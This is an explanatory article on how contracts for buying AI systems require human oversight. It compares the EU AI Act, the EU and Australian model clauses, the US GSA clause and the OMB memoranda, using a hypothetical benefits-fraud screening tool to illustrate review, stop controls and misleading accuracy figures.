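# Human oversight requirements in contracts for buying AI systems

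## What an oversight clause is and whom it concerns

An oversight clause is a term in a contract for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that requires one party to enable or carry out human oversight of the system. Human oversight means that people watch the system at work, judge its outputs and step in when something goes wrong. A hospital that buys software to read scans, or a bank that buys a tool to rank loan applications, usually did not build the system and can see little of how it works. Such a buyer can use the contract to require the seller to explain the system's limits, give staff a way to notice faults, help them interpret the outputs, and let them reject an output or stop the system.

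In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a system that screens claims for fraud. The agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 1% are fraudulent. The system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, and a caseworker reviews each flagged claim. A real agency would not know these rates when it signed the contract. It would have the seller's own test results and perhaps a hunch about how much fraud there is.

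### From specification to renewal

A purchase like this begins with a specification, the buyer's written account of what the system is for and what it must do. The notes to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* urge Australian government buyers to make the specification as prescriptive as possible, and to settle how the parties will report problems and who is responsible for verifying the outputs. The government's lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS) also call an adequate specification essential in their *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). If the specification leaves out the caseworkers' review, a seller could deliver a system with no review screen and still have kept its promises.

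The next stage is the tender, in which sellers bid. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, recommends that agencies ask bidders at this stage for an oversight plan that covers human intervention, and for a proposal on how to divide the work of monitoring the model. An agency has much more leverage before it signs, because several sellers are still competing and it can pick one whose product people can oversee.

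How much a buyer can write into the contract depends on what it is buying. In *Contract clauses*, guidance from the Open Contracting Partnership for public purchasing teams, the buyer of an off-the-shelf system (a standard commercial product sold to many customers) compares the seller's licence terms with its own needs and looks for gaps, while the buyer of a customised system can put its requirements into the contract. The *AI Clauses Project* (2023), from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, makes the same distinction. It includes wording that favours the supplier for off-the-shelf products and wording that favours the customer for customised ones.

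In the acceptance stage, the buyer tests the system against the agreed criteria before taking it over. This is the buyer's best chance to refuse a bad system before daily work depends on it. One Australian purchasing panel sets a default of 45 days for acceptance. The European Commission's *MCC-AI-High-Risk* (2025), a set of ready-made contract terms for public buyers, also requires the seller to test the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer requests it. The benefits agency could use the acceptance period to have a few caseworkers review real flags. This would show whether they can tell why the system raised each flag and whether rejecting one changes anything, which tests of the software alone would miss.

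The buyer then uses the system, which may go on for years. In that time staff leave, the mix of claims shifts and the seller changes the product, so duties to update instructions and report faults matter more than anything the seller did before delivery. At the end of the term the buyer can renew. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's template, an extension runs on the existing terms unless the parties agree otherwise, so a weak oversight clause carries over along with the price.

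An organisation can also acquire AI without intending to when it renews a contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), a policy paper on US state governments, agencies acquire AI partly by renewing broader technology contracts that now include AI features. Procurement offices know how to check cost, a seller's qualifications and compliance with existing rules, but they typically lack the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks. The paper examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, some of which run for a decade or more. It classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

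Those percentages are less clearly damning than they look, because they are shares of provisions rather than of contracts, and none of the categories is specifically human oversight. A single well-drafted oversight paragraph in a hundred-page agreement would barely affect them. Judging by these figures, most of what public buyers sign seems to be stock wording, and an oversight clause will be there only if somebody thought to put it in.

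### The chain of parties

At least five parties have a stake in the benefits agency's purchase. A model developer trains the underlying AI model. The seller builds the screening product around that model and supplies it to the buyer, the agency. In the simplest arrangement, only the seller and the buyer sign the contract. The overseer is the caseworker, who probably had no part in the negotiations and may never read the contract. The person affected is the claimant, whose money is at stake.

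The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, names some of these roles differently. A provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is whoever uses one under its own authority. Often the seller is the provider and the buyer is the deployer, but a firm that only resells someone else's system may be neither.

The agency needs the seller's help because its caseworkers see only a claim and a flag. They do not see what data the developer trained the model on or which sorts of claim it tends to get wrong, and they cannot add a stop control to software that runs on another company's servers. The seller knows some of this information and can build the control. Sometimes the seller lacks the information too, because the model came from another company.

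That last problem is hard to solve neatly because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), through which federal agencies do much of their buying, addressed it in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft makes the contractor responsible for the compliance of any "Service Provider", meaning a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI system without being a party to the contract. The other common approach is flow-down, which requires the main seller to impose the same terms on its subcontractors and suppliers. The final version of GSA's clause narrowed this duty to cover only subcontractors that handle government data, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

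Oversight also concerns the claimant, at the other end of the chain. In the European Commission's text, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and in a benefits case those are mostly the claimant's rights. But the claimant did not sign the contract and usually cannot enforce it. The Digital Transformation Agency's model wording includes an optional term under which affected persons should be able to understand how the system reached a result or what role it played. The European Commission's wording includes an optional duty on the seller to help the buyer explain a decision to the person concerned. The claimant benefits from either term only if the buyer chooses to include it.

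### Three duties under one name

A clause that only requires the seller to "ensure human oversight" does not specify what the seller must do. It could mean any of three things, which differ in cost and in how they fail.

One is a system designed so that people can oversee it, with a screen that shows the caseworker why it flagged a case, a record of what it did, and a control that stops it. The seller can finish most of this work before anyone at the agency logs in.

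A buyer may also want information, guidance or training for its own overseers. Even with an excellent interface, a caseworker may not know that the system does badly on, for example, claims from people with two part-time jobs. Someone has to tell current caseworkers and anyone hired later.

Finally, the contract may require oversight by the seller's own staff. The seller's engineers might notice faults that no single caseworker could see, such as the number of flags doubling overnight. But they would be unlikely to notice that a claimant was flagged because of a typing error in a date of birth, which is the sort of mistake a caseworker catches. Their oversight is therefore a poor substitute for review inside the agency.

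The Digital Transformation Agency's template puts all three duties in a single clause, but their terms vary with the type of purchase. In the version for off-the-shelf systems, guidance for the buyer's overseers is optional, and the seller's staff need not oversee the buyer's own fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model to the buyer's needs). A buyer who fine-tunes the standard product therefore takes on part of the oversight.

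By contrast, when the buyer never uses the AI system itself, the seller does nearly all the oversight before delivery. AGS gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare presentations and reports. Under the Australian model clauses for that situation, the seller must get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the accuracy and reliability of the outputs, and keep detailed records.

### In the loop, on the loop, and too much trust

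A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect, as when an agency cannot suspend a payment until a caseworker has confirmed the system's flag. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a chatbot answers claimants' questions and a supervisor follows the conversations and can switch it off.

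The choice between having a human in the loop and on the loop affects what the buyer should ask for. An approval step has to exist in the software, and the buyer needs enough staff to keep up with it. A supervisor on the loop depends far more on alarms and on a stop control that works immediately. An arrangement can also cover only part of a system's work. The benefits caseworkers are in the loop only for flagged claims, so no caseworker looks at a fraudulent claim that the system passes. An agency that describes this whole process as "human in the loop" would be overstating its oversight.

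Overreliance means that an overseer accepts a wrong AI output, as when a caseworker confirms a flag on an honest claim. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, as when a caseworker sees that a genuine payslip in the file contradicts the flag but discounts the payslip anyway.

The European Commission's clauses use "automation bias" to mean a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's outputs. This definition merges the bias with overreliance, although the bias is only one cause of overreliance. A caseworker with ninety files to clear by Friday might confirm every flag without particularly trusting the system. A warning about bias, which is what a seller can most easily supply, would do little for that person. A lighter caseload, which only the agency can provide, might help.

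### Model clauses, mandatory clauses and statutory duties

Oversight wording can have different legal force depending on where it comes from. Model clauses are ready-made terms that a government or association publishes for buyers to adapt, and they bind nobody until they are in a signed contract. The European Commission labels its set a working document that does not reflect an official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it. Wall notes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that neither public bodies nor private companies are legally required to use the European clauses, though private companies can borrow them.

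AGS warns that the Australian clauses are not a complete contract and that buyers must select clauses and tailor them to the use and its risks. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, is more pessimistic about the European project. He expects public buyers who hope for "plug and play" guidance to be disappointed, and doubts that model clauses can get past an initial stage without heavy investment in worked-out options for their annexes. His objection has some force for oversight in particular, because the European Commission's February 2025 text leaves the specific technical and organisational measures to an annex, and the term that makes the annex binding is optional.

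A mandatory clause is one that a purchasing authority orders its own officers to use. GSA wrote in its draft that the contracting officer "must insert the clause" in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. It issued the final version as a class deviation, a departure from its usual purchasing regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a large language model (the type of AI behind most chatbots), or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid, but once it signs the contract, they bind it and the government enforces them.

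A statutory duty comes from legislation and applies whether or not the contract mentions it. The EU AI Act places its strictest product duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems, which are those in categories the Act lists. The European model clauses largely follow these duties. One reason to repeat them in a contract is that the buyer gains its own remedies, such as refusing acceptance, and doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. A contract can also cover systems outside the high-risk categories, and the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for those. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its terms apply in stages, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains. A buyer who signs before a particular duty applies can have it by contract from the first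 day of use.

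## What the main contract texts require of sellers

The European and Australian model clauses take most of their oversight wording from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, so the Act is the place to start even for a buyer outside Europe. The European texts list what overseers should be able to do, while the clause from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, mostly lists records that the system should produce.

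### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. The benefits agency's screening tool would probably be one, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that do purely preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. Scoring individual claimants for fraud looks a lot like profiling, so a seller probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that the tool only sorts claims for caseworkers.

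The article requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It then sets out what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do.

They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor how it runs, so that they can spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The European Commission's 2021 proposal used the words "fully understand", but the final Act changed "fully" to "properly". The weaker word is more realistic, because even the developers of modern AI models do not fully understand them. For the caseworkers, proper understanding might mean knowing roughly how often the tool flags honest claims and which kinds of claimant it gets wrong most often.

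Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, as the screening tool does. The requirement covers only awareness, so a provider does not have to show that overseers who know about the bias resist it.

The next item is interpreting the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. If the AI system shows a score of 0.8 beside a claim, a caseworker needs to know whether it means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high rank among this month's claims.

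Finally, overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A supervisor who stops the tool affects all 10,000 claims that month, not just the one whose outcome a caseworker changes by rejecting a flag. In a benefits agency, a "safe state" presumably means that payments continue while the tool is off, but the Act does not specify this.

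The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the parties could disagree about how much oversight a given system needs. The provider also only has to make oversight possible, so it could comply in full even if the agency's caseworkers confirm every flag they see.

The Act specifies a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

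### How the Act divides the work

Article 14(3) lets the provider arrange oversight in either or both of two ways. The provider can build measures into the system before putting it on the market, when that is technically feasible. It can also identify measures that the deployer should carry out. In the screening tool, a button for rejecting a flag would be a built-in measure. A rule that a second caseworker must check any flag that would stop a payment would be a measure for the agency. The provider has to think of both in advance, and Article 13 requires it to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use.

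This division is sensible, but it gives the provider some latitude, and adding a line to a manual costs much less than building a feature into the software. A buyer can limit that latitude by listing in the specification the measures the seller must build.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's share of the duties. The agency must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Authority is probably the easiest of these to neglect. Even a well-trained junior caseworker arguably lacks it if they need a manager's permission to reject a flag.

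The deployer has other duties that feed into oversight:

- It must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the logs are under its control.
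- It must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must describe how the body will carry out the oversight measures. Within these limits, Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. The provider therefore does not control how many caseworkers the agency employs or how many files each of them gets, although both could easily determine whether the oversight works.

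A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency bought a general document-sorting tool and then set it to score claimants for fraud, it would probably take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The original provider would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A buyer with such plans should raise them before signing, because a seller's standard terms may well contain such a prohibition.

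Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. The buyer's contract with the seller doesn't bind those suppliers, but this requirement helps because the seller's own supply contracts should contain something it can pass on to the buyer.

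### When the European duties apply

Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits, recruitment and policing. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The postponement did not change Article 14's list of oversight abilities.

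The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

If the benefits agency puts the screening tool into service in January 2027 and the design stays much the same, it could run the tool for more than three years before Article 14 binds the seller. During that period, the contract would be the main source of any oversight duty, and if the contract is short, it might be the only source for as long as the contract lasts.

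### The European model clauses

The European model clauses are based on a set that the City of Amsterdam began developing in 2018 for municipalities buying algorithmic systems. Amsterdam's terms focused on transparency and distinguished between technical information about the algorithm, information about the choices made in developing it, and explanations that a citizen could use. The European clauses keep the format of a standard schedule that a public buyer attaches to its ordinary contract, and add duties modelled on the AI Act, including human oversight.

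A network of public buyers published the first European set of contract clauses on 29 September 2023, according to the European Commission, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act's wording. It had one version for high-risk systems and another for other systems. The updated set follows the Act as adopted on 13 June 2024. It has a full version for high-risk systems, a light version that buyers can adapt for other systems, and a commentary on how to use them.

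The full version of the model clauses requires the seller to design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", the Act's own phrase. It then repeats Article 14's list of the abilities overseers must have almost item for item, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. This list therefore gives a European buyer very little that the Act doesn't already contain.

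Article 14 and the model clause differ in who owes the duty and when. Article 14 binds the provider, which might be a company the buyer has never dealt with. The model clause binds whoever signed the contract as supplier, so a reseller owes the duty even if another firm built the product. The clause also ties the oversight measures to delivery, and they can include training for the buyer's employees.

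The clauses contain little about the buyer's own staffing, understandably, since they were written to protect buyers. A contract can therefore include the whole European oversight article even if nobody at the agency has time to oversee the system. Article 26 fills that gap for high-risk systems once it applies.

Article 14 imposes no duty on purchases under the light version, so the buyer chooses whether to include any oversight terms. A chatbot that answers questions about office opening hours may need little more than an off switch. A tool that suggests training courses for unemployed people might need most of the full list, even if the Act doesn't class it as high-risk.

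### The Australian clauses

Australia published its model clauses on 17 March 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency developed them with support from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), which lists the EU AI Act and the European model clauses among the sources the drafters considered. The clauses had separate sections for services in which the seller uses AI and for systems that a seller develops for a particular buyer. AGS suggested that buyers of off-the-shelf systems could also use the clauses as a resource.

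Clause 5.1 of that set, on human oversight, requires the seller to design and develop the system so that people can effectively oversee and monitor it. It also sets requirements for the seller's own overseers and for the information and guidance the seller gives the buyer's overseers. The surrounding clauses support this oversight, for example by requiring the seller's testing and monitoring to identify hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) and model drift (a decline in accuracy over time as conditions change).

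The agency later published a full contract template on BuyICT, the Australian government's website for technology purchases. The template is written for systems that run as a cloud service, so buyers who want to run one on their own machines have to add terms. It has two sets of AI clauses, and the buyer keeps one and deletes the other. Clauses 38 to 42 are for off-the-shelf systems. Clauses 44 to 50 are for bespoke systems, and for off-the-shelf systems that the seller also installs, configures and monitors.

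The two sets start with the same requirements. The seller must ensure that people can effectively oversee and monitor the system, with suitable interface tools. The seller's own overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it, "so that signs of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance can be detected". That phrase comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The EU reworded it before adopting the Act, but the Australian text keeps the proposal's wording.

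After that, the sets differ. Clause 45.1, in the bespoke set, requires the seller to give the buyer's overseers information and guidance so that they can understand the system, monitor it, interpret its outputs correctly, and decide to ignore, override or reverse them. Clause 39.1, in the off-the-shelf set, has nearly the same list but marks all of it as optional.

The bespoke clause requires the seller to inform the buyer's overseers of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output, though neither set uses the term "automation bias". The off-the-shelf clause has no equivalent, even among its optional items. This omission is hard to justify, because staff can over-rely on a standard product as easily as on a bespoke one, and the seller of a standard product could write the warning once and send it to every customer.

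The exception for the buyer's fine-tuning makes more sense, because a seller of a standard product can't be expected to watch over changes the buyer makes to it. But the exception limits only the duty on the seller's own staff. If the buyer has included the optional guidance for its overseers, the seller still owes that guidance after the buyer fine-tunes the system, at least for the underlying product.

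The off-the-shelf set also weakens several related duties. The bespoke set requires the seller to supply information that lets the buyer understand the logic behind an individual output, but the off-the-shelf set makes this optional, along with user instructions and user training. The off-the-shelf set still requires automatic logs, and the seller must give the buyer access to them throughout the contract.

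Both BuyICT clause sets, bespoke and off-the-shelf, require a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system immediately, either when the buyer instructs the seller or through a tool the buyer can operate. The off-the-shelf set is stricter about when the seller must use it, requiring the seller to stop the system as soon as the seller becomes aware of an AI incident or hazard. In the bespoke set, that duty is optional, and a seller who reasonably thinks that stopping would cause worse, irreversible harm must contact the buyer to agree on what to do.

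A buyer who uses the off-the-shelf set also needs to check its cross-references. The optional term on user instructions requires them to describe the human oversight measures "referred to in clause 45.1.1", but that clause belongs to the bespoke set, which the buyer will have deleted on the template's advice. The correct reference is presumably to clause 39.1.1. A court might well read it that way, but correcting the reference before signing would be cheaper than a dispute.

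The template's notes suggest more concrete measures for the specification, such as prompts that remind users to examine outputs critically, or several outputs for users to choose from. They also suggest setting out the roles of the seller's staff in oversight. Clause 45.1 requires the seller to comply with any technical and organisational measures in the specification, so an agency that wants its caseworkers to record a reason before confirming a flag can make this part of the oversight duty by including it in the specification.

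### The American clause, from draft to final text

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, went through three main versions in 2026. The March draft covered AI capabilities in general. Its paragraph (e)(3), headed "Human Oversight", began by requiring the contractor to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability."

The rest of the paragraph in GSA's draft was about traceability. It applied to systems that work in intermediate steps, for instance by reasoning through a problem, retrieving documents, or acting as an agent that carries out a series of tasks. Such a system had to summarise the steps between input and output and make the summary available in the output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen. At minimum, the summary had to include:

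- the intermediate actions and decision points;
- which model handled the request, where the system chooses between several, and why;
- how the system retrieved information, with full attribution of sources, including direct links and relevant excerpts.

An official who asked such a system about the rules for a housing grant could have seen which documents it used and read the passages behind its answer. This requirement is more specific than anything in Article 14 and easier to test, because the buyer can check whether the links and excerpts are there. The paragraph was much vaguer about intervention, and did not say whether a "means" of intervention had to include rejecting an output, stopping the system, or both. The draft also did not mention automation bias or require training for the government's overseers.

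Other paragraphs filled some of the gaps by requiring the contractor to supply, on request, existing documentation of the system's known biases, limitations and performance. The contractor also had to give officials a way to report operational concerns without first classifying them as incidents. That was useful because the draft's 72-hour incident reports used a definition from federal information security law that usually wouldn't cover a system merely giving bad advice.

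The draft also differed sharply from the Australian clauses on oversight by the seller's staff. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, which meant the seller's staff could look at the data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it would stop the seller's engineers from routinely reading outputs to check for problems, leaving more of the oversight to the agency.

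An agency and a contractor could agree to revise certain paragraphs for a particular order, such as those on change management and data portability. Paragraph (e), which contained the oversight duty, was not among them, so that duty was one of the less negotiable parts of the draft.

Industry objected strongly to the draft, and GSA published a revised version for comment on 17 June 2026. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) states that the new draft concerned the safeguarding of data within large language models. This made its scope considerably narrower. If the benefits agency's screening tool is a statistical model with no language model in it, as it could well be, only the March draft would have covered it.

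The revision made other concessions. The law firm alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists a trade-secret exception to the documentation duty and a requirement that the government give notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating for cause. The June text also dropped the March draft's licence for any lawful government purpose, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

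GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, Will reports, and some from industry were critical. A duty to summarise a model's intermediate steps is difficult for any seller that does not own the model. For example, a small firm that builds a product on a large developer's model gets only the records the developer chooses to expose. But if the government dropped the duty because such sellers couldn't meet it, nobody would have much reason to ask developers for better records.

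Paragraph (f) of the final text, in force since October, keeps the traceability part of the old paragraph (e)(3) in a weaker form. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a contractor whose system acts as an agent must provide a summary covering the steps the system recorded, its choice between models, the sources it retrieved and access for human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. The summary must be available through a documented programming interface, which lets other software fetch it, with an audit trail for administrators.

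The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor can use its best efforts to develop it and offer an interim means.

The disclaimer is accurate and probably useful, because an overseer might otherwise mistake a tidy list of steps for the real cause of an answer and trust it too much. The limit to recorded functions is more worrying, because a contractor whose system records little could meet the requirement with a thin summary. A buyer can reduce that risk by specifying in the order which records it needs. Zava recommends pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing, which would also show the buyer what to ask for.

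Zava's account of paragraph (f) covers only records and access to them. It mentions no counterpart to the March draft's "intervention", so an agency that wants its staff to have a reject function or a stop control should specify one. The government has a contractual power to stop using a model. Under the March draft, it could suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while Will reports that the final text allows suspension "at any time". The government holds that power as a customer, and it does not give the official using the system a control for stopping it.

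The final clause is stronger on changes to the model. If the contractor finds that a material change has reduced the model's performance or truthfulness, or loosened its guardrails, it must tell the government within seven days. Before replacing a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old one for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government can also run its own automated tests on the system as its users see it. These terms help overseers notice when a system has got worse, a task that the Article 14 list includes without explaining how to do it.

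The final text also requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the buyer configures and deploys the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The buyer presumably has to do the configuring. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion, as Will notes, so some agencies may have it for systems they bought before October and others may not.

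### What American agencies must do themselves

Besides the GSA clause, the United States has two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They contain the nearest American equivalents to most of the duties that Article 26 places on deployers. The memoranda bind federal agencies and affect sellers only through contracts.

Memorandum M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This roughly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. The fraud tool would probably count as high-impact if a federal agency used it to suspend benefits, whether or not it contained a language model. The agency must test the system before use, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the system's operators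 and ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, the system should have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected should be able to seek human review or appeal where appropriate.

If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it until it does, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies therefore have their own reason to want products that people can oversee. An agency could buy a system that fully complies with the GSA clause but be unable to use it lawfully because the product has no workable way for a person to intervene.

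Memorandum M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to include contract terms that support the minimum practices, allow ongoing testing and monitoring, and require the seller to give notice before adding new AI features, so that AI doesn't appear unannounced in a product the agency already has. The memorandum leaves most of the wording to the agencies, and GSA's clause supplies some of it. GSA's March draft explicitly tied the clause to M-25-21 by requiring the seller to supply the information an agency needs for the impact assessment under that memorandum.

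The US therefore divides duties less clearly than the EU, where a single law requires the provider to identify the oversight measures and the deployer to carry them out. A US agency has to work out what its overseers need and then get it from the seller. The memoranda at least make the organisation that employs the overseers responsible for human oversight. Australia's template comes closest to putting all the duties in one document, but a contract that mainly lists a seller's duties can do little to make an agency train or staff its own team.

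### The texts side by side

The table covers only the seller's duties. "Mandatory" means the duty applies whenever the text does, and "optional" means the buyer has to choose to include it. The Australian bespoke column also covers off-the-shelf systems that come with the seller's installation and monitoring services. The last column follows Will's and Zava's accounts of the final GSA clause, and a dash marks a duty that neither mentions.

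| Seller's duty | EU AI Act, Article 14 | EU model clauses, high-risk version | Australian template, off-the-shelf | Australian template, bespoke | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA final clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory, as a "means" of oversight | — |
| Help the buyer's overseers understand capacities and limits | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, through documents on request | — |
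| Help them detect malfunction | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, through change notices and test access | Mandatory, through change notices; best efforts on test access |
| Make them aware of over-reliance | Mandatory | Mandatory | Absent | Mandatory | Absent | — |
| Help them interpret outputs | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, through summaries of steps | Mandatory for agents, where the system records its steps |
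| Enable them to reject or override an output | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory | Unspecified "intervention" | — |
| Provide a control that stops the system | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Unspecified "intervention" | —, but the government may suspend use |
| Have the seller's own staff oversee the system | Absent | Absent | Mandatory, except for the buyer's fine-tuning | Mandatory, as the specification sets out | Absent | — |

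## Teaching overseers what the system can and cannot do

The phrase "capacities and limitations" comes from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not define it. A capacity is presumably something the system does reliably on a stated kind of case, and a limitation is a kind of case, input or use it handles badly. For the benefits agency, "finds nine in ten fraudulent claims" is a capacity, and "often flags honest people with two part-time jobs" is a limitation. "The system may make mistakes" is true but much less useful, because it gives a caseworker no reason to treat one file differently from another.

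A seller can pass on this knowledge in four ways. Documentation is the technical record of how the developer built and tested the system. The agency's data specialists might read it, but its caseworkers almost certainly won't. Instructions for use are a manual for the system's operators. In a training session, someone explains the system and answers questions. In supervised practice, caseworkers work through files for which the trainer knows the correct answers, then learn where they and the tool went wrong. Practice costs the most to arrange, and none of the clauses or laws below requires it by name.

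### The Australian instruction and training clauses

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's template, the seller of a bespoke system must give the buyer's overseers "relevant information and guidance", but this duty doesn't specify a manual or a course. Separate clauses cover user instructions and user training, and they are optional for both bespoke and off-the-shelf systems. If the buyer of a bespoke system leaves them out, the seller still has the general duty of guidance. The buyer of an off-the-shelf system who leaves out every optional item has little more than a requirement that the system be transparent enough to understand and use appropriately.

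The user-instructions clause has further options inside it. If the buyer includes only the outer clause, the seller must deliver instructions on time and update them with every substantial change. The buyer has to choose separately to require that they be accurate and comprehensible, and again to require particular contents. Without those choices, a seller could hand over a manual that covers installation and never mentions an error. The full list of contents includes:

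- the system's capabilities and limits, including known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may harm people or their rights;
- user actions that may affect performance, including the type or quality of the inputs;
- any cleaning or conversion that data needs before it goes in;
- how far the system can explain its own decisions;
- changes the seller has already planned;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation;
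- how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The item on inputs may be the most useful to a caseworker. If the screening tool misreads poor scans, anyone can spot a blurry payslip without knowing how the tool works. The list does not include error rates, which appear only in a drafting note to the bespoke set, among the details a buyer may want when asking about an individual output. An agency that wants error rates in the manual should say so in the specification.

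The training clause requires the seller to train the buyer in the "installation and use" of the system and to meet any training requirements in the specification. An optional addition requires the seller to offer training when it updates the system. Training only in how to operate the system would arguably satisfy the basic wording, so the specification matters here too. The template's notes suggest that the specification cover initial training, ongoing training after updates, and support for users with questions. The clause also doesn't specify who trains staff the agency hires later, or who pays for that training.

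### The European instructions for use

Instructions for use become compulsory for high-risk systems once the postponed duties begin. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* is similar to the Australian list, but it adds the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with the metrics used. The provider must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect this accuracy and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of people. That last item is close to what the caseworkers need. A buyer could leave "when appropriate" out of its own contract and name the groups it cares about.

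A seller could give an accuracy figure that is correct and still misleads. In a month with 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, the screening tool flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. It classifies 9,495 claims correctly, so the manual could truthfully describe it as 95% accurate. But about 85% of its flags fall on honest claimants. A caseworker who assumed that 95% of flags were right would start nearly every review with the wrong expectation. (A tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.)

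The share of flags that turn out to be right is a more useful figure, but the seller can't calculate it alone because it depends on how common fraud is among this agency's claimants. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, nearly half the flags would be right, with no change to the software. The seller should therefore state separately how often the tool flags fraudulent claims and how often it flags honest ones. The agency can then combine these rates with its own estimate of fraud to calculate the share of flags that would be right.

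### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the Act is weaker but broader, covering AI systems of every risk level, including chatbots, and it already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the Digital Omnibus changes, reduced this to taking measures "to support the development of AI literacy". According to its preamble, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular.

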